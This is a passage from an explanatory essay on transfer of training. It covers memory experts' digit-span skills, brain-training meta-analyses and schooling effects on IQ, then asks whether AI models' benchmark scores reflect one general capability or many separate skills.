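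The other student, BB, learned a code that covered every possible string. He had first tried ordinary practice, but after 300 trials his span was still about eight digits. He then memorised a noun for every pair of digits, using consonants that stood for the digits, so that 40 was "rose" and 78 was "coffee". With 40 landmarks, he could recall 80 random digits if he had five seconds for each. At two seconds per digit, he averaged fewer than six correct pairs.

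Kliegl and colleagues conclude that the code and the landmarks are easy to learn and that only speed takes a lot of practice. This may also explain why Chao Lu has a normal digit span despite his record for reciting pi. According to Hu and colleagues, he turns digits into images and connects them in vivid stories, which may be too slow for a test that allows one second per digit.

### What a champion's brain does

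If memory experts improved some general memory system, their brains might work unusually whenever they memorised anything. To look for this, Chauvin and colleagues collected more than 13 hours of brain scans from Dellis, a six-time US champion, during visits in 2015 and 2021.

In one task, Dellis and two controls memorised sets of three to seven words by repeating them, and Dellis used none of his techniques. All three showed similar patterns of brain activity. The hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories of facts and events, was more active while they memorised the words than while they recalled them, which is the usual finding.

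In another task, Dellis used his own method to memorise a pack of cards, seeing three cards at a time for six seconds. This time his hippocampus was more active during recall than during memorising. The caudate, which is involved in linking cues to responses and in learning skills, was active in both phases. Regions involved in vision and navigation were more active during memorising than during recall, which fits his description of placing scenes along a route.

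A group study is consistent with this. In *Superior memorizers employ different neural networks for encoding and recall*, experts recalled an average of 34.5 out of 40 digits, while controls recalled 10.8. While memorising, the experts showed more activity in visual areas and in the retrosplenial cortex, which Chauvin and colleagues link to searching a memory palace.

Chauvin and colleagues conclude that Dellis did not improve his general-purpose memory. His technique converts cards and digits into places and stories, which people remember much more easily. The scans are consistent with this conclusion but can't establish it alone. The two tasks differed in material and length as well as in method, and the controls could not do the card task, so nobody knows how an ordinary brain would respond to it. Typical brain activity also doesn't show how many words Dellis could have memorised by repetition.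 The researchers accept that he may have been born with a talent for the method of loci, because they have no scans from before his training.

### How far an encoding system reaches

If skilled memory theory is right, an expert's advantage should extend only to material that the expert can encode in the time available. This limit may not match the line between digits and other material. SP's advantage covered only some digit material. SF's running times gave him no way to code consonants, and probably nobody in the snowflake experiment had a ready-made image for each snowflake. If an expert learned to translate a set of symbols into digits, the advantage should extend to those symbols too, although the extra step would take time.

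This explanation risks being circular if we judge whether the code applies to new material only by how well the expert does on it.

Mahadevan's case shows how hard this can be to settle afterwards. Thompson and colleagues argued that he stored digits by a modified form of paired-associate learning, in which one item becomes the cue for another, and they counted this against the theory. Ericsson and colleagues counted his methods as learned encoding techniques, which the theory allows. A theory that accepts any learned technique as a code can explain almost any expert. To test the theory properly, researchers need to know the code first and then choose material that does or doesn't fit that code.

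Ericsson describes experiments that did this with JC, a waiter who could remember up to 20 complete dinner orders without writing anything down. In the laboratory, the orders were random combinations of eight main courses, five degrees of cooking, five salad dressings and three side dishes, 600 possible orders in all. JC memorised them much faster than students, and faster than other waiters who regularly remembered orders.

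He thought aloud as he worked, so the researchers knew how he coded each part of a meal. They then made lists that had nothing to do with food but fit the same codes.

| Part of the order | How JC coded it | Matching new material |
|---|---|---|
| Salad dressing | By initials: blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar, thousand island became BOOT | Five flowers with different initials |
| Cooking of the meat | As a rise and fall along a scale from rare to well done | Lengths of time from a second to a week |
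| Side dish | As a pattern: potato, rice, rice, potato became ABBA | Three metals |
| Main course | Mainly by linking it to the customer's position | Eight animals |

After two or three sessions, JC was almost as good with flowers, times, metals and animals as he was with dinner orders. His study times also followed the same pattern, rising over the first four customers and falling at the fifth, because he stored a table of eight as two groups of four. Describing his skill as "a memory for dinner orders" would not have led us to predict that it would transfer to these other categories.

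The researchers also gave him material designed to prevent him from using his codes, and his performance became much worse. In at least one condition, he recalled items in the order he heard them instead of grouping them by category as he did with dinner orders.

SF's training might have failed to help with consonants because they were unfamiliar as test material or because his code did not fit them. His test could not separate these explanations, but the experiments with JC do. Flowers and metals were also unfamiliar to JC as test material, yet he could still use his skill on them because their structure matched his codes. However, JC is only one person, and he needed a few hours of practice before his skill transferred fully to the new lists.

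## Does training people on one task improve their other abilities?

JC's skill worked on flowers and metals because they fitted the codes he had developed for dinner orders. The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth proposed a general rule of this kind at the start of the twentieth century. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) describes experiments in which they tested people on similar tasks before and after practice on one task. In one experiment, people practised marking every word containing both an e and an s until they were much faster, and were tested on marking other words. In another, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after each guess. They became much more accurate, but all except one improved less on other shapes than on the shape they had practised.

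Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves another only to the extent that the two share *identical elements*. For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge a triangle's area by comparing it with that rectangle. Someone who has noticed that they usually guess too low can correct for this with any shape. In their view, words like "attention" and "memory" cover many separate abilities, and practising one of them need not improve the rest.

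SF fits this view well, since remembering digits as running times did not help him remember consonants. But he spent more than 250 hours on a single, very specialised task. Most people who take up chess or an instrument practise something more varied, so their results are a better guide to whether memory experts are typical.

### Chess, music and working memory

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, which is 7 or 8 points on an IQ scale. Stronger players also did better than weaker ones on tests of reasoning, mental speed and memory. Chess might make people cleverer, or clever people might be more likely to take it up and do well.

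Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments in which children took chess or music lessons or trained their *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind and work with it for a short time. The table shows the average benefit to school subjects and general cognitive abilities, in standard deviations. A benefit of 0.10 would move a child from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

| Training | All experiments | Passive control groups | Active control groups |
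|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one does some other new activity. Children who start a new programme may do better on the final tests because they are excited or expect to improve, and in a comparison with a passive group this looks like a benefit of the chess or music. When the control group was active, most of the benefit disappeared.

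Working-memory training raised scores on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations against active controls and 0.46 against passive ones, so the experiments could detect improvement when it occurred. This near transfer seems to be real, and expectations explain little of it, since the gains were almost the same against both kinds of control.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled 14 meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants, including adults and people who played video games. Far transfer, or improvement on tasks unlike the one trained, averaged 0.12 standard deviations across all experiments. It fell to 0.00 when they included only experiments with active control groups and corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The averages for different programmes differed no more than expected by chance.

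These experiments usually involve much less practice than SF had. In *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 55 studies, the median amount of training was seven hours. That may be too little to change a general ability, but memory experts practise for hundreds or thousands of hours and still seem to have little or no advantage with material like snowflakes. Their improvement at the trained task is unusually large, but its narrowness looks typical.

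Fu and colleagues also separate two kinds of working-memory training. In span training, which closely resembles digit span, people recall or recognise a list after a short delay. In updating training, people have to keep revising what they hold in mind as new items arrive. Span training improved abilities outside working memory by an average of 0.008 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about −0.10 to 0.12. Updating training improved them by 0.120.

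The small benefit of updating training may be a placebo effect. Fu and colleagues did not require studies to have an active control group, and Gobet and Sala estimate that placebo effects in working-memory training can reach 0.15 to 0.20. The difference between the two kinds of training could also be due to chance (p = 0.076).

Fu and colleagues also found that updating training helped with span tasks more than the reverse, though this difference was uncertain too. If it is real, identical elements alone can't easily explain it, because two tasks share the same elements whichever one a person practises. They suggest that a demanding task exercises everything an easier one needs, while the easier task exercises only part of what the demanding one needs.

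### Memory palaces compared with n-back

Memory athletes learn a technique, whereas most working-memory programmes have people repeat a demanding task. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Dual n-back working memory training evinces superior transfer effects* (2021). Fifty young adults trained in the method of loci, 50 practised dual n-back, and 48 had no training. In dual n-back, a person sees squares in different positions while hearing consonants, and responds when the position or the consonant matches the one from *n* steps earlier.

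Over 20 days, the n-back group improved from about two steps back to nearly six. The method-of-loci group also became much better at its own task, memorising words. Before and after the training, everyone took a digit span test and a change-detection test, which requires remembering where objects were.

| Test | n-back | Method of loci | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span before | 9.30 | 9.62 | 9.50 |
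| Digit span after | 10.14 | 9.98 | 9.67 |
| Change detection before, hardest level (milliseconds) | 819 | 761 | 791 |
| Change detection after, hardest level (milliseconds) | 740 | 726 | 773 |

Li and colleagues report that n-back training and method of loci training both raised digit span, but only n-back training made people reliably faster at change detection. The evidence that the method of loci raised digit span is weak. That group gained 0.36 of a digit and the untrained group gained 0.17, a difference of about a fifth of a digit. The n-back group gained about two-thirds of a digit more than the untrained group.

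The n-back group also started out slowest at change detection, so it had more room to improve, and its accuracy did not improve more than the other groups'. Because the control group did nothing, some of the n-back group's gains may have come from expecting to do better.

The method of loci works for its usual purpose. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* (Ondřej, 2025) combined experiments on adults and found that the method improved immediate recall of items in order by 0.88 standard deviations compared with repeating them. Ondřej rates the evidence as low to very low quality, mainly because many of the experiments had a high risk of bias. Most used word lists or texts. The experiments support teaching the method to someone who has a speech to learn, but they don't show that this person will remember more when not using it.

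### The case for far transfer

Some researchers think these averages hide real benefits. In 2019, Green and 47 other specialists in cognitive training argued that every programme is different, so it makes little sense to ask whether "brain training" works as a whole, and that inconsistent methods make studies hard to compare. Gobet and Sala reply that if some programmes worked and others didn't, results would vary more than expected by chance, and they found no sign of such variation. Their reply is convincing for the kinds of training that researchers have studied many times, though it can't rule out a new programme that works.

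Another defence is that training helps some people and not others. Gobet and Sala point out that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, the training must make others perform worse, which seems unlikely.

Researchers also disagree about whether the type of control group matters. Au and colleagues (2020) found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups, and *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis with the same conclusion. Gobet and Sala object that Au and colleagues combined meta-analyses that shared some experiments, and that they mixed far transfer with near transfer, where the type of control group matters little. According to *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects*, meta-analyses that separate the two types of control group typically find no far transfer.

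Researchers disagree about what counts as an "active" control group. A laboratory in Padua reported that working-memory training gave older adults medium to large benefits on both similar and dissimilar tasks, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another study used the same training but gave its control group a demanding visual search task, and found a small benefit on similar tasks and none on dissimilar ones.

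Positive results continue to appear. *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years* reports a modest improvement in reasoning after attention training. *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* reports that older adults got better at remembering to do things later, such as taking medication after breakfast. The second result may not be very far transfer, since the training exercised working memory, which people need to keep an intention in mind. Even if training does nothing, about one test in twenty will reach the usual standard of significance by chance, so other laboratories need to repeat these findings.

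### Why practice changes what digit span indicates

Digit span has been part of intelligence tests since Alfred Binet's scale of 1905. It makes sense there because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, analysed ten tests that 1,091 people in Scotland took at about the age of 70. The tests covered reasoning, mental speed, memory for stories and repeating digits backwards. Every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.16 to 0.62. Psychologists call the single statistical dimension behind this pattern the general factor of intelligence, or *g*.

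*Memory span as a measure of individual differences in memory capacity* reports a weak link between digit span and other memory tasks, but this is not strong evidence against a general factor. The correlation between digit span and recall of word lists was 0.12 among 38 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.4.

Digit span correlates with other abilities, but raising it through practice doesn't raise them. We can see how both can be true by trying to estimate SF's intelligence from his digit span.

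The average span among those 38 people was 7.41 digits, with a standard deviation of 1.26, so SF's span of 80 is 57.6 standard deviations above average. IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so converting his span directly would give him an IQ of 100 + 15 × 57.6, or about 964. A better estimate would allow for the imperfect correlation between digit span and IQ. If the correlation were 0.5, we would expect his IQ to be half as many standard deviations above average, which still gives about 532.

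A little practice can inflate an IQ estimate while leaving it believable. SP, the student who learned historical dates, improved from 7 to 10 on a standard digit span test. Converting these scores directly to IQ gives about 95 before training and 131 afterwards. An examiner who didn't know about the training would have no reason to doubt the 131, which would put SP in about the top 2% of people.

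The estimates are wrong because digit span depends partly on general ability and partly on things specific to digits, including practice. Most people have never practised, so practice explains almost none of the differences between them, and a long span is some evidence of general ability. SF's extra 73 digits came from practice, so they are not evidence that he was good at reasoning.

Suppose digit span and general ability have a correlation of 0.5 in untrained people. Some of them then practise, by amounts unrelated to their general ability or original span. If the standard deviation of their gains is three times the original standard deviation of digit span, the correlation falls to 0.5 / √(1 + 3²), or about 0.16. Digit span would then be almost useless for estimating general ability, even though nobody's general ability had changed.

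Practice doesn't have to weaken the correlation. If everyone gained three digits, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would still be 0.5. But the old conversion to IQ would overestimate everyone's IQ, because it is based on an average span of about seven digits. We could still use span to compare people who had gained equally from practice, but not to compare them with untrained people.

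### Schooling and literacy

The best evidence that training can have broad effects comes from studies of schooling. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Because people with higher IQs tend to stay in education longer, the paper included only studies that tried to separate this tendency from the effect of schooling.

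| How the studies isolated the effect of education | Average gain per year (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for scores on an earlier intelligence test | 1.2 |
| Using changes in policy that kept some people in school longer | 2.1 |
| Using birthday cutoffs that put children of similar ages in different school years | 5.2 |

The studies of birthday cutoffs tested children of about ten and found a gain of 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the benefit lasted into adulthood. The policy changes also improved scores on tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed, and their overall benefit showed no sign of shrinking by about the age of 70.

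Other studies find benefits for abilities that schools don't usually teach as subjects. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling improved working memory as well as knowledge and reasoning in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11.

In *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability*, Coutrot, Kievit and colleagues (2025) measured navigation with a mobile game in which players memorise a map and then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints. The UK had raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16, starting with people born in 1957, so they compared about 40,000 British players born shortly before or after that year. The reform improved navigation by the equivalent of 0.8 IQ points. Many players would have stayed in school anyway, so the effect on those who stayed because of the law was probably larger.

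Extra schooling doesn't always have a measurable benefit. *Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling* cites research that found a German schooling reform had no effect on cognitive abilities later in life. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether higher education raises intelligence, because earlier intelligence tests are unreliable, so adjusting for their scores may not fully remove the original differences between people.

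Learning to read also seems to improve abilities that don't involve reading. Adults who can't read find it harder to remove the first sound from "tin" to make "in", or to list words that begin with p, according to *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*. *A Review about Functional Illiteracy* explains that people become aware of individual speech sounds as they learn to connect sounds with letters, not spontaneously. This fits the idea of identical elements, because reading an alphabet requires dividing words into sounds.

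The differences extend beyond language, but their cause is less clear. *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function* found that older people in India who could not read did worse in every cognitive domain tested, even though the participants had less than a year of schooling on average. This could be due to illiteracy itself, or to poverty and fewer opportunities for stimulating work. *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory* found that memory in three hunter-gatherer societies was related to schooling and numeracy, but less strongly to literacy.

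Schooling might have broad effects because it improves general ability, or because it teaches many different things. Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested these explanations with their Scottish participants, who had also taken an intelligence test at age 11. They compared three statistical models. In the first, education improved the general factor, which then raised scores on all ten tests. In the second, education also had direct effects on some tests. In the third, it had only direct effects on particular tests.

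The model with only direct effects fitted best. It linked education to better scores on seven of the ten tests. The other three, including repeating digits backwards, required people to hold a short sequence in mind. If this model is right, education can raise an IQ score by improving many of the skills that contribute to it, without improving general ability.

However, all three models fitted the data well, and the participants were all born in 1936. Judd and colleagues also found that working memory improved in children, which suggests that the pattern may be different soon after schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had a much larger collection of studies but could not settle the question, because most of them measured performance on particular tests and not the general factor.

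## Do AI models that lead in one domain also lead in others?

Schooling may raise an IQ score by improving many separate skills rather than one general ability. A new AI model often beats older ones at mathematics, coding and science all at once, and the reason is similarly unclear. One underlying ability may have improved, or the developer may have worked on each subject separately.

The pattern itself is strong. Epoch AI took more than a dozen benchmarks and measured how similarly each pair ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the order on one is no help in guessing the order on the other. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. (One passage on Epoch AI's page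 reverses the last two figures, but that would contradict its own conclusion that correlations are slightly lower across categories.)

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that when we pick two models at random, the one that does better at coding will also do better at mathematics about three times out of four. With a correlation of 0.79, as for two tests in the same domain, the same model would lead on both about four times out of five. A model's lead in one domain is therefore a good reason to expect a lead in another, and a second test from the same domain is only a little easier to predict.

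### How to summarise many correlations

Ten benchmarks make 45 pairs. Researchers show the correlation for each pair in a correlation matrix, a grid with one row and one column for each benchmark.

Principal component analysis summarizes the benchmark scores with fewer numbers. It puts all the benchmarks on a common scale, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. When the correlations between benchmarks are all positive and similar in size, the first component is close to a plain average of the scores.

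If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. With twelve tests and a correlation of 0.79, that is (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or about 81%. With no correlation, the share is one-twelfth, or about 8%.

A large first component shows that scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't show why. In the invented example of four developers, mathematics training had no effect on law, yet the two scores had a correlation of 0.98. The first component would account for (1 + 0.98) / 2, or 99%, of their variance.

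Many of the studies use factor analysis, which is similar but allows each test some error of its own. This suits benchmarks because a quirk such as prompt wording can affect one benchmark and no other, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If there is only one factor, multiplying two tests' loadings gives the expected correlation between them.

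### From three factors to one

The first results pointed to several abilities rather than one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors described the scores best: comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning; and language modelling, which means predicting the next piece of a text.

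Models that had received instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which a single ability could not explain. But 29 models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, many of them were different sizes of the same model, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly.

A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found a strong general factor. The researchers started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Every correlation between the twelve tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

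This does not mean that AI models are more "general" than people. Ilić and Gignac note that their tests were less varied than a good human intelligence test and included no spatial problems. Nine of the twelve came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions. AI tests can also have thousands of questions, which raises correlations by reducing the effect of luck on scores.

Scores on similar subjects were also not always more closely correlated. Scores on law, business ethics and philosophy had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on health. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, though both sets were short, so luck partly explains the result.

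Ilić and Gignac also asked whether the factor reflected intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) or achievement (success at the kinds of problem a model had trained on). They left the question open, although Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says they concluded it was achievement. Correlations alone could not have settled it, because a student can get good marks in every exam either by being intelligent or by studying hard for each one.

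Later studies used harder benchmarks and found an even stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. Its loadings were 0.94 for a test of graduate-level science and 0.93 for a programming test, which implies a correlation of about 0.87 between the two. The lowest loading was 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects.

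Buyers also want to know how well models do real work, and some newer benchmarks imitate it. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed July 2026 scores for 96 model versions on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitated professional work or multi-step tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. The work benchmarks did not form a reliable factor of their own.

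Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from other information:

| Information used | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

The three factors predicted only slightly better than a plain average. This suggests the average misses something, though the advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods built on decision trees. The other eleven benchmarks always included three work benchmarks, so the 77% does not measure how well academic tests alone would predict scores on work benchmarks.

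Specific strengths also appear in the largest collection of models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 openly available models and found a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models usually did better, but improvement on one benchmark could coincide with worse performance on another. Many of the models are modified copies of a few base models, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

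### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one number predicts so much, researchers could give each model a single score. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. The index helps compare old and new models, which have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. Old models score near zero on new benchmarks, and new models score near 100% on old ones.

Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability number, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. In its simplest form, the expected score is

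1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score approaches zero for much less capable models and 100% for much more capable ones, and the slope determines how quickly it rises with capability. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, which makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

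Epoch AI rates models on an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with at least four benchmark scores. A highly specialised model may get a low rating even if it excels in its own field. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

The index describes performance on some benchmarks better than on others. Its correlation with individual benchmarks has a median of 0.90 but falls as low as 0.46. These figures overstate the fit because the index uses the same benchmarks. Epoch AI itself calls a single capability number "over-simplified".

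There are also separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160. These indices help show a model's relative strengths, which can't be seen from the general index alone.

### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate because newer models do better on most tests. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. One set of scores in Epoch AI's comparison runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test.

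Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models and found that release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Taking square roots gives correlations with release date of about 0.69 and 0.85, and multiplying these gives 0.58. The two tests would therefore have a correlation of about 0.58 even if their scores were unrelated among models released at the same time.

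Krakauer then removed the trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. Models that scored higher than expected in one domain tended to do so in the others.

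Zhu made a similar adjustment to the 2026 scores. The main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Release date probably explains part of the general factor, but there is little sign that it explains all of it.

Removing the trend also removes real progress. If a general ability has been improving since 2019, it will closely track release date, so adjusting for date will hide much of the improvement. The adjusted figures are therefore best for comparing models of similar age, and they don't show what caused the progress.

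Size creates a related problem because a larger network may help with both law and mathematics. Their scores would then rise together even if learning mathematics did nothing for law. Developers often release a large model and a cheaper, smaller one on the same day, and the large one is better at most things. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Zhu reports that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusted another set of scores for the expected effect of scale, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

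### Choosing between close rivals

Someone buying a model in 2026 is probably comparing a few recent models with similar scores. The correlation between benchmarks is likely to be lower among those models than across a range as wide as GPT-2 to the latest Claude.

Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation among all models, and u is the spread of the smaller group's scores on the first test divided by the original spread, the new correlation is

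ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the correlation between scores on a coding test and a mathematics test is 0.68. If we keep only models with similar coding scores, halving the spread of those scores, the correlation falls to 0.34 / √(1 − 0.4624 + 0.1156), or about 0.42.

With a correlation of 0.68, coding scores account for about 46% (0.68²) of the variance in mathematics scores, and other factors account for the remaining 54%. Halving the spread in coding scores divides their contribution by four, to about 12 points, while other factors still contribute 54. Coding then accounts for 12 of 66 points, or about 18% of the variance, so the correlation falls to about 0.42, the square root of 0.18.

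In the earlier bet, the better coder would now be better at mathematics a little less than two times out of three. The odds have changed only because we are comparing a different set of models. The calculation assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. It also applies strictly to ordinary correlations, while Epoch AI's are rank correlations, so 0.42 is only approximate.

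Range restriction also matters for the claim that the general factor has been declining. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed their scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
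| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. In Krakauer's explanation, developers had all relied on larger models and more data before they began to specialise. Reasoning models did better than other models on hard mathematics and science, but their advantage was smaller on tests of knowledge.

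That may be right, but the 64% figure is very weak evidence for it. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, because there are so few models. Krakauer accepts that the last period has too little data for a statistical test.

The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models. Krakauer argues that it can't be due to release dates, because there is little time for a trend within a period. But the period with the higher figure lasted 13 months, and the next only about six. Scores had also risen, leaving less room for good models to differ on the easier tests. If the spread of scores had halved between the two periods, range restriction alone would have reduced a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72, almost exactly the average in the later period.

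Zhu's results are also evidence against a collapse of the general factor. They come from July 2026, long after reasoning models became common, and the first component still accounts for 79% of the variance. But Zhu's models cover a wide range of ability, so the correlations among the few best models could be much lower.

### One ability or many?

The general factor is consistent with both possibilities Epoch AI describes: a "deep" one, in which models have a single underlying ability, and a "contingent" one, in which developers pay for each improvement separately.

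AI has at times looked like each of these. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which was better than any human at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks without separate training for each one.

In its essay, Epoch AI looked for signs of the contingent world in the second component of its benchmark data. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark listed. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

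The essay's writer first interpreted this component as being good at carrying out tasks but bad at vision, and perhaps at mathematics too. A colleague shown the component said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on models that write software and carry out tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability governed everything, their lead should have extended to mathematics too. The essay therefore treats this "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world.

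The evidence is limited. Most models had not taken most of the tests, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models, and the pattern got its name only after the results were in. But the pattern continued in later models. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general index would suggest.

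The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index. These scores are consistent with two explanations. If skill in each domain depends on developers' work in that domain, Anthropic must have put more work into mathematics. If models have a strong general ability, progress in other areas might eventually have improved mathematics without special effort.

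These specialities count against the purest version of the deep world, where specialising would be impossible. More plausibly, a general ability helps in every domain and extra training helps mainly in one. The specialities are small compared with overall progress. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the general index, so a specialist can fall behind a newer general model even in its own field.

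Krakauer looked for specialisation in another way, by subtracting the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of trade-offs, such as knowledge coming at the expense of coding.

Most of this result follows from arithmetic. The first component was almost a plain average of the five tests. If we subtract a model's average from each of its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on at least one other. With five tests, this makes the average correlation between the remainders about −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

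The correlation stayed positive between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and writing short programs. The two mathematics tests ended up in different groups, perhaps because difficulty mattered more than subject. With only 19 models, this finding is tentative and needs testing on other data.

AI developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which suggests that general progress alone doesn't improve models enough in every field. But they might do this even if the training also helped in other fields, so we can't infer from their spending how much it does.

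The difference matters for forecasting. In the deep world, a model that improves at mathematics and coding should also improve at jobs nobody trained it for. In the contingent world, AI could still improve at almost everything, but only while developers kept paying for each improvement. It would make little progress on jobs nobody was paying for, and an average of benchmarks that covered only popular subjects would not show this.

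Epoch AI's essay proposes testing models on an unusual task that developers had not trained them for, to see whether the generally stronger models do better at it. This would be similar to testing memory experts on snowflakes.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between ten models' scores on visual puzzles and their average scores on standard benchmarks. Each puzzle involves working out the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. GPT-5 solved about 28% and Qwen3-VL-235B, an openly available model, solved about 49%. People average about 81%, and guessing would give 12.5%.

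Ten models are too few to establish that general leaders have no advantage on unfamiliar material, although this looks like a snowflake result for AI. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, which just includes the 0.68 that is typical of benchmarks from different categories. The puzzles also came from a published collection, so some developers may have trained on similar ones.

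According to the essay, outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model unless they know its training data. To get evidence as clear as the evidence from SF, researchers have to control some of the training themselves and see which other scores change.

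## Does training an AI model in one domain improve it in others?

Researchers can test whether a language model's skills transfer by training it in one domain and testing it in others, much as Chase and Ericsson tested SF on consonants. Unlike Chase and Ericsson, they can also keep a copy of the model without that training for comparison.

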